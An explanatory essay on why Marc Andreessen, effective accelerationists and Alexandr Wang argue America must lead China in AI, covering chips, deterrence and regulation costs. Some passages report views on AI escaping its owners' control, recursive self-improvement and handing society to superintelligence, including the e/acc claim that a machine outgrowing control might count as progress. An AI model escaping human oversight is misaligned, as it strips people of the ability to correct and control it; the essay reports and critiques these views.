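# Why some tech investors and accelerationists say America must lead in AI

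## What do Marc Andreessen and the effective accelerationists argue?

Since 2023 a group of American technology investors, company founders and online writers has argued that the greatest danger in artificial intelligence is that China gets ahead, and that regulation would make America lose its lead. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote the best-known version of this argument in a June 2023 essay. He has allies in effective accelerationism ("e/acc"), an online movement that began in 2022 and whose members believe technology, especially AI, should advance as fast as possible.

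Andreessen created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser (Shin 2023, in Fortune), and later co-founded the browser company Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz started the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z. The firm buys stakes in young companies in AI, cryptocurrency, health, finance and business software. It also invests in defence and manufacturing under the label "American Dynamism". It managed $45 billion by June 2025, according to Uncapped's *Marc Andreessen from a16z* (2025), which also lists Andreessen as a director of Meta. He therefore has money at stake in how governments treat AI companies.

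Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and the "lead" is how far the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, usually given in months. Many participants in the debate think the two countries are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, and then superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all such work. Training and running models takes computing power, or "compute", which comes mostly from specialised chips. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Some developers publish their models' trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. These models are called "open-weight", though Andreessen and many others say "open source".

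In July 2017 China's State Council, the central government's cabinet, published a plan for the country to keep pace with the leading nations in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan set a target of one trillion yuan for the core AI industry in 2030. It also included using AI for public security and to keep society stable.

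### The argument of "Why AI Will Save the World"

The essay came out at a moment of alarm. In March 2023 an open letter with thousands of signatures had asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months, and in May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told a Senate hearing that he favoured licences for the most powerful models. Andreessen's answer, "Why AI Will Save the World", which Andreessen Horowitz published on its website, runs to about 7,000 words, most of them on why the alarm is mistaken. China enters only near the end. Put in order, the argument has six steps:

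1. AI is a tool. People build it, own it and control it, and it has no goals of its own.
2. Human intelligence improves nearly everything people care about, and AI adds to human intelligence.
3. The Chinese Communist Party wants AI for controlling its population and intends to export that use of it.
4. Rules born of panic shield large companies from competition and put the United States on the defensive.
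5. The greatest risk in AI is therefore that China, and not the United States and the West, comes to dominate it.
6. The remedy is speed, both in developing AI and in spreading it through the economy.

Andreessen supports the benefits claimed in step 2 with social science findings that more intelligent people do better at work, in health, in learning and in much else. Those findings compare people with one another, so they do not show what happens when everyone gets the same AI assistant. Still, few of his opponents deny that AI could bring very large gains.

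He reaches step 5 by elimination. Before discussing China, he considers five common fears about AI and accepts one. On jobs, he argues that machines lower prices, which leaves people with money for other things, and that this new demand creates new work. He thinks this would hold even if machines took over every job that people do now. On inequality, he argues that the owner of a technology gets richest by selling it to everybody, and he cites Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and moved on to cheaper models. He worries less about harmful content than about the people who would police it, because he says each narrow list of forbidden speech on social media grew into a wider one. The fear he accepts is that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will use AI, but he replies that the law already forbids almost everything they might do with it and that defenders will have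 AI too. He also thinks a ban would fail, since AI is mathematics and code and anyone can learn to build it.

Andreessen also rejects the fear that AI will itself turn on people, calling it a "category error". He argues that AI is not alive, that evolution never gave it a drive to survive, and that it will no more wake up than a toaster will. He adds that those who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis and no way to tell when the danger is near.

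The ranking of risks depends on this first premise in two ways. If owners fully control AI, then what it does depends on who owns it, and an authoritarian owner becomes the greatest danger. And if AI cannot act against its owners, going faster carries no danger of that kind. Without the premise, anyone who chooses speed has to weigh the harm from a Chinese lead that speed might prevent against the harm from systems that developers release before they can control them. Andreessen does not make that comparison because he assumes the second harm is zero.

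Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster does not justify putting the risk at zero. A chess program is not alive and did not evolve, yet it plays to win. The risk depends on whether training can leave a system pursuing something its makers did not choose. Researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Andreessen uses the word for the filtering of what chatbots may say, so he attacks "AI alignment" as censorship without addressing the technical problem. His demand for a testable hypothesis was a better objection, because in 2023 the case for loss of control did rest largely on theory, and experiments could answer his complaint.

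Step 3 is Andreessen's claim that China sees AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop", and will spread it abroad wherever it builds 5G networks, lends money for infrastructure or supplies popular apps. In remarks a month later, reported by Fortune (2023), he said that Chinese suppliers tell presidents and prime ministers their equipment will help control the population, and that many leaders find this attractive. The 2017 plan's language on public security gives good grounds for the worry about surveillance, but "full stop" goes too far, since the plan also sets out an industrial policy with revenue targets. Chinese developers compete on several fronts at once, which Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities.

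For step 4, Andreessen borrows a story economists tell about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" wanted the ban because they believed drink did harm, and "bootleggers" wanted it because they sold illegal liquor. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argues that the bootleggers in AI are chief executives who would make more money if the government licensed a few sellers and kept out startups and open-source rivals. This is called regulatory capture, where established companies shape rules to keep competitors out. His main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and he says the same banks then grew much larger.

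All of this concerns competition between American companies. The claim that regulation would also hand the lead to China is separate, and the essay offers almost no argument for it beyond a sentence about panics putting the West on its "back feet". A law could entrench Google and OpenAI without changing America's lead, or it could slow every American company equally and entrench none of them.

Andreessen also applies the bootlegger test to his opponents, and suspects anyone who is paid to warn about AI. As an investor in AI companies who writes against AI rules, he fails the same test. But he says that exposing motives is not enough and that arguments must be answered on their merits, which should apply to his own arguments as well.

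### The five-part plan

The essay ends with a five-part plan. Large AI companies should be free to build as fast and aggressively as they can, but the government should not protect them from competitors. Startups should have the same freedom, and should neither get government help nor face government-backed rivals. Open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. Governments and companies should work together to use AI to defend against misuse. To counter China, the United States should combine the efforts of its companies, scientists and government to make American and Western AI dominant worldwide, eventually including in China. The closing words, "We win, they lose", echo Ronald Reagan's summary of his policy towards the Soviet Union, and Andreessen presents the whole plan as a repeat of Reagan's Cold War strategy.

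In most of the plan, Andreessen wants the government to stand back, but in the part on China he calls for a national effort that includes the government. He does not explain what officials would do or how anyone would know that America had won. He also does not ask for export controls, which were then eight months old. If AI is as impossible to contain as he claims when he argues against a ban, then China will have it whatever happens, and "winning" must mean something other than keeping it from China. He did not explain that meaning until later.

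Washington was receptive to the China argument. By July 2023 Andreessen was saying, in the remarks Fortune reported, that conversations there changed the minute China came up. In October he was a guest at one of the closed AI forums that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held for senators. His written statement repeated the five-part plan and added a national security argument.

### Effective accelerationism and the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

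That same month Andreessen published a second, more sweeping text, the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) highlighted his claim that, because AI could save lives, any pause that lets people die preventable deaths "is a form of murder". The charge applies equally to what some safety researchers call pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. At the end of the manifesto Andreessen listed its "patron saints". The first names included Beff Jezos and bayeslord, the pseudonymous Twitter writers who had set out the principles of e/acc.

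Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and later founded a chip company, Extropic. Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023. Verdon had announced the e/acc movement under that name in May 2022, in a tweet that left many readers asking what it was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) gave the movement a theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

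The theory starts from physics. Drawing on the work of the physicist Jeremy England, the two writers argue that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy from its surroundings and disperse it, and that life arose this way. They see evolution, intelligence and capitalism as further cases of the same process, working at different scales and speeds. They then cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it, and infer that a civilisation adapts fastest when it tries many things at once. They argue that regulators reduce this variety, work from crude models and incomplete information, and cannot steer a system as complicated as an economy. They conclude that people should let the market discover what a new technology is good for, and help the process along.

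This argument has two large gaps. Fisher's theorem describes natural selection among organisms that inherit their traits, and the notes give no reason to think that companies or laws follow it. The wider gap is between what the universe tends to do and what people ought to do. A reader commenting on the post illustrated this with the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her body feed younger living things.

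The founding notes make no case for an American lead. They mention the Chinese Communist Party once, in the phrase "CCP-style panopticon", as an example of a state that can see everything its people do, and argue that central control would fail even then. If so, China's system should fall behind by itself given enough time, which is a reason to be calm about China. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes an earlier founding text's claim that the engine of technology and capital "cannot be stopped". If that is true, the process hardly needs any one country to lead it.

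Andreessen and the effective accelerationists also disagree about what AI is. Andreessen's argument depends on AI being a mindless tool that its owner will always control. Beff Jezos and bayeslord expect consciousness to emerge from intelligence at sufficient scale, say they have no particular loyalty to biological life, and want intelligence to move into other materials so that it can spread to the stars. In their view, a machine that outgrew its owner's control might count as progress. Both sides want AI to develop faster, but someone persuaded by the e/acc notes has a reason to doubt the first premise of "Why AI Will Save the World".

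The national argument came later, from Andreessen, who made it in his 2023 essay and again in the manifesto. There he writes that a technologically strong America is a force for good and that democracies weak in technology lose to autocratic rivals. Individual e/acc supporters may repeat this argument, but it does not follow from the movement's principles, which favour faster growth of intelligence wherever it happens. Andreessen took enthusiasm and a contempt for "deceleration" from e/acc.

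### From "Little Tech" to "who runs the world's AI"

Over the next three years Andreessen kept his conclusion but changed several of his arguments for it. In March 2024, in comments reported by Fortune (2024), he took up the comparison between AGI and the atomic bomb and argued that American AI labs were full of security holes that Chinese spies could exploit. If he is right about security, speed alone cannot secure a lead, because a rival can steal what the faster country builds.

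Four months later Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, turned the position into a political programme for startups, which they call "Little Tech". They called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, and American technology supremacy a "first class political issue on par with any other". Startups, they argued, are critical to that supremacy. By this reasoning, a rule that burdens a small company is a strategic loss to the country, even when the rule has nothing to do with China. Their firm has since used this argument to fight AI bills in Congress and the states. In April 2025 Semafor (2025) reported the view of Anjney Midha, then a general partner at the firm, that "We must win" the race with China, and that people everywhere will choose American AI so long as it is the best available.

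In June 2025, on the podcast Uncapped, Andreessen likened the contest with China to the Cold War and described AI as the coming "control layer" of society. *Marc Andreessen & Jack Altman* (Andreessen and Altman, 2025) also discusses AI as a test for Western civilisation. Neither phrase was new, but "control layer" appears in the 2023 essay's passage on censorship. Andreessen then feared control by American activists and officials who wanted to decide what AI may say, whereas by 2025 he feared control by China.

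Andreessen's 2026 statements come closest to explaining what he means by winning. In January, in The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* (2026), he called the contest a "two horse race" and said that awareness of it had greatly improved the politics of AI in Washington, where neither party now wanted to do anything that would stop America from beating China. In February, in The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen* (2026), he said the question is which AI eight billion people will use, and compared it to the earlier struggle over whether countries would buy their 5G networks from the Chinese company Huawei. He said the world will run on American or Chinese AI unless open source displaces both. He cared partly because of the models' values. Chinese developers test their models on Marxism and the thought of Xi Jinping, and he wanted his grandchildren to learn from American models instead.

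This is a contest over adoption, so a country can lead in capability and still lose. A Chinese model some months behind the American frontier, but free to download and cheap to run, could become what most of the world uses. Andreessen recognises this problem. In the February conversation he said that Kimi, a Chinese model, had reached 95 per cent of the capability of the latest version of Claude, from the American company Anthropic, at a fraction of the price. In January he had said that once someone proves something is possible, others seem to catch up without much trouble, even with far fewer resources.

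He had also changed his view of who builds Chinese AI. In 2023 he wrote that the Communist Party was developing it. By 2026 he was telling audiences that DeepSeek, whose model startled American investors in January 2025, grew out of a hedge fund, had not been chosen by the state as a national champion, and had probably surprised the Chinese government too. He said its success set off a race among Chinese companies to release open models. He now describes a crowded, competitive industry, much more like Silicon Valley than the central planning in his 2023 essay. Chinese companies can still answer to the Party, though, and their models carry its limits on speech.

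Horowitz draws a gloomier conclusion from the same events. *Ben Horowitz* (2026), Andreessen Horowitz's summary of an April interview, gives his view that the United States has already lost the cultural side of the contest. He blames the Biden administration for favouring closed models in the hope of keeping secrets, which he thinks was never possible. Meanwhile, he says, American companies and universities adopted DeepSeek's open model, along with the values in its weights. His remedy is American open-source models, although China could use those too.

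Andreessen now has a formal role in advising on policy. *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), a June 2026 conversation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, introduced him as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The conversation covered competition with China and export controls. Andreessen also returned to his 2023 complaint, arguing that many of the biggest barriers to progress lie in regulation, policy choices and infrastructure rather than in the technology.

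## What does Alexandr Wang mean by an "AI war"?

Alexandr Wang also wants America to stay ahead of China, but he first argued for this on military grounds. In July 2023 he told a House Armed Services subcommittee that the country that brings new technology into warfare fastest and most effectively "wins", Time reported. He said China was spending three times as much as the United States on developing AI tools, and called AI "China's Apollo project".

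Wang grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where his parents worked as physicists at the national laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 2016, as a 19-year-old MIT student, he founded Scale AI, which supplies the data that AI models learn from. Scale first prepared images for makers of self-driving cars and later worked for OpenAI, Google and Meta. It also sells to the Pentagon, which gave it a $249 million deal in 2022, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale, and Wang went to run AI at Meta.

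Wang explained the phrase "AI war" in a 2022 essay, *The AI War and How to Win It*, and meant it fairly literally. He predicted that within ten years AI would plan battles better than human commanders, and swarms of autonomous drones would outfight forces that people operate. He also predicted that whoever won in AI this decade would dominate economically and militarily for the next fifty years. He feared that China might invade Taiwan within five years, in which case the United States would have to fight with whatever AI it had by then. He therefore wanted the Pentagon to move a quarter of its budget to AI-enabled weapons and systems by 2032, and to build "data supremacy" from the data its ships, aircraft and sensors produce.

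Some of the evidence in Wang's essay is weaker than its tone suggests. Wang cited Pentagon wargames that China won, but conceded that AI was not the reason. China's 2017 AI plan is stronger evidence because it describes AI as a chance for "leapfrog development" in national security.

### The letter to President Trump

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war." The ad pointed readers to a letter published by Scale AI with five steps for the new administration.

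The first step was to spend more and to spend it differently. Wang wrote that China's government spends about ten times as much as America's on AI "implementation and adoption". He gave no source, but his 2022 essay shows how he calculated a tenfold figure. There he estimated that in 2020 the Chinese military spent $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion on AI and the Pentagon spent $800 million to $1.3 billion, about half as much. He got the tenfold figure by comparing the share of each military budget that went to AI. That ratio is higher because America's total military budget was almost four times China's. Wang has said twice, three times and ten times, for different measures. If the letter's figure comes from the 2022 calculation, it presents a ratio of budget shares as a ratio of money spent.

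He also wrote that leading technology companies put about 60 per cent of their AI investment into compute, 30 per cent into data and 10 per cent into algorithms, while the US government puts roughly 90 per cent into algorithms. He gave no source for either split. In an interview about the letter with Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, he explained that "algorithms" included academic and theoretical research. That weakens the comparison, because governments fund university science that companies have little reason to pay for. The figure for data is also doubtful. Wang, whose company sold data, put spending on data at half of spending on compute in the letter. Two months later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote that AI companies spend the vast majority of their money on compute, far more than on data.

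Wang asked for a task force to review all the regulations that affect AI jobs. He cited estimates of up to 50 million new jobs and $15.7 trillion in economic output by 2030 without naming a source. The $15.7 trillion figure matches a 2017 projection by the accounting firm PwC for the whole world, so it does not measure what America would gain from beating China.

His third step was for every federal agency to become "AI-ready" by 2027, which mainly meant converting government data into a form AI systems can use. The fourth was an energy plan, in the first 100 days, to produce the cheapest electricity in the world. This proposal has a clearer basis than the spending figures, because data centres need a lot of power. In a May 2025 talk, published by CSIS as *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), Wang pointed out that China's generating capacity had risen steeply while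 America's had stayed roughly flat.

The last step was to ensure safety "without stifling innovation". Wang's plan differed here from Andreessen's, which did not include government testing of models. Wang asked the White House to have agencies find out where existing rules cover AI and where they need new ones. He also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards body, to develop ways to test AI systems, and he favoured testing frontier models for unforeseen risks. At CSIS he defended the AI safety institutes that about a dozen governments had set up, and denied that they were cells of "doomers". He thought the American institute could write standards for the rest of the world, and that companies and the military would adopt AI more widely once they could check how well it worked.

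But Wang told Albergotti, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal." He supports testing as long as it does not make America lose its lead, but he did not say what should happen if a test found a serious danger in a model that the country needed to stay ahead.

Scale stood to gain from much of this. It sells data, helps agencies prepare their own, builds AI for the military and tests models. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale as its first outside evaluator. Transformer points out that Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's main AI appointees, had been a managing director at Scale. This doesn't make Wang insincere. He took military work when it was unpopular in Silicon Valley, and he told the CSIS audience that some employees left because of it. He said his conviction came partly from a trip to China, where every AI company he visited was working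 on facial recognition and surveillance. But his commercial interest is a good reason to want sources for his numbers, especially those that make data look important.

### Doha and Washington

A month after the letter, Wang defended it at Web Summit, a technology conference in Qatar. The interviewer, Felix Salmon of Axios, asked the audience who agreed that America must win the AI war. Fewer than six people raised their hands, according to Axios' *Global AI fight* (2025), and almost everyone else who voted disagreed. *America's AI war* (2025), a hostile account by the Turkish broadcaster TRT World, put the number in favour at two. A show of hands is a poor opinion poll, but the audience came from the countries whose choice of technology Wang thinks will matter.

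Salmon also asked what the war was about. Wang replied that nearly every country will end up building its AI on either American or Chinese technology, and that the question is which ideologies are "baked into" it. This is close to Andreessen's later argument about adoption and far from drone swarms. Salmon then brought up Edward Snowden, who revealed in 2013 how widely American intelligence agencies collected foreigners' data, and asked whether a country in the Middle East or Africa had a good option. By TRT World's account, Wang answered that American technology was better and closer to the values of free speech. That may be true, but it does not address spying. Wang accepted that models should reflect cultural differences between countries, and said Scale worked on this. Qatar had signed a five-year agreement that same day to use Scale's AI tools in government services, so at least one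 government was willing to buy American technology.

At CSIS in May, Wang returned to the military meaning. He described "agentic warfare", in which AI agents take over slow staff work such as operational planning, and named Thunderforge, a Scale project for the US command in the Indo-Pacific. He also proposed a national reserve of AI data, a little like the petroleum reserve. He said that economic and military strength were at stake, and that there "might be" a winner-take-all dynamic because AI systems that improve quickly may keep pulling ahead. Even a short lead could be decisive if that dynamic exists, but otherwise the contest looks more like ordinary competition between large economies, and "war" is the wrong word for it.

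### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day before Wang's letter. Within a week its iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Many people concluded that a lab with few advanced chips could now match the American ones, but Wang disagreed. He told CNBC that, as he understood it, DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and could not talk about them because of American export controls. Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk replied "Obviously". Saleem's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions* reported that Nvidia, by contrast, called DeepSeek's work fully compliant with the export rules.

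DeepSeek's own research paper does not establish how many chips the company had. The CSIS analyst Gregory Allen told Congress that, according to the paper, DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, for 2,788,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed for China to satisfy the first export rules. That comes to about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. Two thousand chips could do the work in two months, and DeepSeek could have owned very few others or very many. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated soon afterwards that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, but that only around 10,000 were H100s and most of the rest were weaker versions made for China. If that estimate is correct, Wang was about right on the total but wrong about the type of chips.

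Later reports support his broader suspicion. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell line. According to Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), suppliers had installed them in data centres in countries where their sale was legal, let inspectors check them, then taken them apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia called such a scheme farfetched. Two months later a senior American official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. This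 evidence concerns later chips or China as a whole, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s in January 2025.

Wang soon drew a different lesson from DeepSeek. At CSIS he said that Chinese labs had matched frontier American models with far less computing power, so winning on compute was not enough, because algorithms and data mattered too. The two statements can both be true, since American labs had many more than 50,000 chips. But the first suggests that America should enforce its export controls better, and the second that the controls will not decide the outcome. When his interviewer, Allen, asked about the controls, Wang called the topic complicated and did not ask for stricter ones.

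### Deterrence in "Superintelligence Strategy"

In March 2025, between the letter and the CSIS talk, Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The paper is more careful than the letter, and its central idea is hard to reconcile with a call to win a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would have good reason to stop it. The state might keep control of the system and gain overwhelming power over them, or it might lose control and endanger everyone. Either outcome would threaten the rivals' survival. They could spy on the project, disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres, which are large and hard to hide. A state that understands this should not make the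 attempt. The three authors call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already exists.

Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking advanced chips, guarding the trained parameters of powerful models and building in safeguards against misuse. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and making more chips domestically. "Superintelligence Strategy" rejects both a national bid to monopolise superintelligence and a "hands-off" policy that would spare developers from testing. The hands-off policy is close to what Andreessen wants.

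The letter can be read in line with this scheme. Its requests for electricity, usable government data and wider adoption belong under competitiveness, and Wang did not ask Trump for a crash programme to build superintelligence. In that reading, "winning" means staying strong without threatening anyone's survival. But Wang has often gone further. His 2022 essay asked for "AI Overmatch", an overwhelming advantage, and at CSIS he said it was possible that the winner would take all. A Chinese official who believed him would have the motive for sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes. Assurances that America was only being competitive would not help much, because the same data centres can serve customers or train a superintelligence, and outsiders may not be able to tell which they are doing.

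Deterrence would also slow America down. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), mutual deterrence holds back both sides' AI development, whereas in a race each side tries to slow only the other. The paper treats deterrence as a promising alternative to racing, but warns that it could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. So the better security America needs to stop China stealing its models could make MAIM more dangerous.

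### At Meta

Wang changed jobs three months after the paper and is now Meta's chief AI officer and head of its Superintelligence Labs, so he is trying to build the technology whose dangers he had analysed with Hendrycks and Schmidt. His employer, Mark Zuckerberg, argues for spreading the technology widely. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety and doubts that AI is safest in a few hands. He is writing about individuals and institutions, not countries, but anyone who holds that view and also wants one country to win needs to explain how the two positions fit together.

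Wang wrote on X on 22 November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", after the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the post, in which he wrote that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. According to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026), he found it equally hard to imagine them controlling a system a thousand times smarter than they are in every field.

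Wang called it "lazy thinking" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe, and wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) interpreted this as a rebuke to Anthropic, some of whose staff think people should eventually hand some authority to superintelligent systems. Wang did not name Anthropic, which replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

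An American company could cause the danger described in this post as easily as a Chinese one, so winning the AI war would not remove it. Wang's examples of how to respond also conflict with his earlier ranking of leadership over safety. After readers reacted with alarm, he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model by months, and to Zuckerberg's call for most computing power to go to serving customers instead of to AI that improves itself. In a race he had described as possibly winner-take-all, a delay of months is a real disadvantage. Meta has kept building, however, and raised the lower end of its planned capital spending for 2026 from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October.

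## Would regulation cost America its lead?

Andreessen's 2023 essay gave little argument for the claim that regulation would give China the lead, but within about a year his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, was campaigning on it. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The firm paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

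In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause barring states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters of the ban warned that America would otherwise lose the AI arms race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China by out-innovating it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. President Trump kept seeking a ban on most state AI laws, but according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a public backlash against data centres had made one even less likely to pass.

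In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Transformer reports that it raised over $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It is not clear that this money achieved much. After the November 2026 midterms, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well, though AI seemed to decide votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

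Many people who make this argument would profit if lawmakers accepted it. Andreessen Horowitz, as Techdirt points out, has a stake in OpenAI. OpenAI has used the China argument since at least 2017, when Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its 2025 advice to the White House, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

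Having a stake in the outcome does not make advocates of the race wrong. Transformer grants that some of them are "true believers", and discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. So both sides have backers with a stake. Whether regulation would cost America its lead depends on how long the lead is and how much of it a given rule would use up.

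### How big is the lead?

In November 2026, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put the American lead at six to nine months. He wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China and that the gap is still widening. He gives no source for either number, so both are best treated as one informed observer's estimates.

Abiri cites older measurements from Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the top American model's advantage over the top Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Abiri concludes that leads in AI disappear within months.

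These figures probably overstate how far China caught up. Once both countries' models get most of the questions on a test right, the gap has to shrink, even if one model is much better at harder work. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, and most people don't ask a chatbot to do anything near the limit of its ability. A gap in percentage points also can't be converted directly into months of lead.

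Compute gives another rough check on the size of the lead. In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that America had ten times China's compute, giving it a lead of one to two years. On the same scale, a sevenfold advantage would be worth about 10 to 20 months, which is more than Dan Wang's estimate of six to nine. If both estimates are roughly right, Chinese labs are doing better than their chips alone would allow. Wang says one way they do this is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He also says they rent or smuggle chips. Alexander does not think they get more out of each chip, and found no strong evidence of this in DeepSeek's models or in Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI.

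Most of the advantages that Dan Wang credits for America's lead have little to do with light regulation of AI. American labs can buy the best chips, earn far more revenue, and attract researchers from around the world, including many from China. He thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. China's great advantage is electricity. Since 2020 it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with about 200 in the United States. Rules that delay American power plants or data centres could therefore matter more to the lead than rules about testing models. Andreessen and Alexandr Wang have both complained about barriers to building, and their case is stronger on that subject.

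### What would safety rules cost?

Alexander argues that safety rules cost too little to matter. He looked at the main American bills, chiefly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which would require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties, report dangerous results and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Both bills have since become law. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It therefore doesn't apply to the startups that Andreessen says he wants to protect.

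To estimate the cost, Alexander started with the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities. He put these at about $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work itself. He expected OpenAI's next big training run to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about 0.1 per cent. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for outside audits and technology to track where chips are, which he expected campaigners to ask for next. The total of 2 per cent would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold.

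Alexander compared this with chip exports, using projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. Smuggling at its usual rate would reduce this to 10 times, and if America also sold China advanced chips, it would fall to about twice. On these numbers, export policy matters far more than safety testing. Alexander complains that some of the people who most fear regulation also favour selling the chips, and cites David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

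Alexander concedes that much stricter safety rules might one day slow America a great deal, and that rules on how people use AI could already do harm. He says Colorado's 2024 AI Act requires schools, hospitals and employers that use AI in decisions to check it for discrimination every year and to let people appeal. Many small organisations bear this burden and may decide AI isn't worth the trouble, and he thinks China hopes to win by putting AI to use faster than America does.

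The writer Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of these points but not with the conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that rules burden a company by much more than the expense of complying with them. His example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, work in the legal department. He says they slow the business by far more than 2.5 per cent, because other teams have to wait for them. He also expects compliance work to discourage the young researchers whom AI labs want to hire, and expects rules to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of September 2001.

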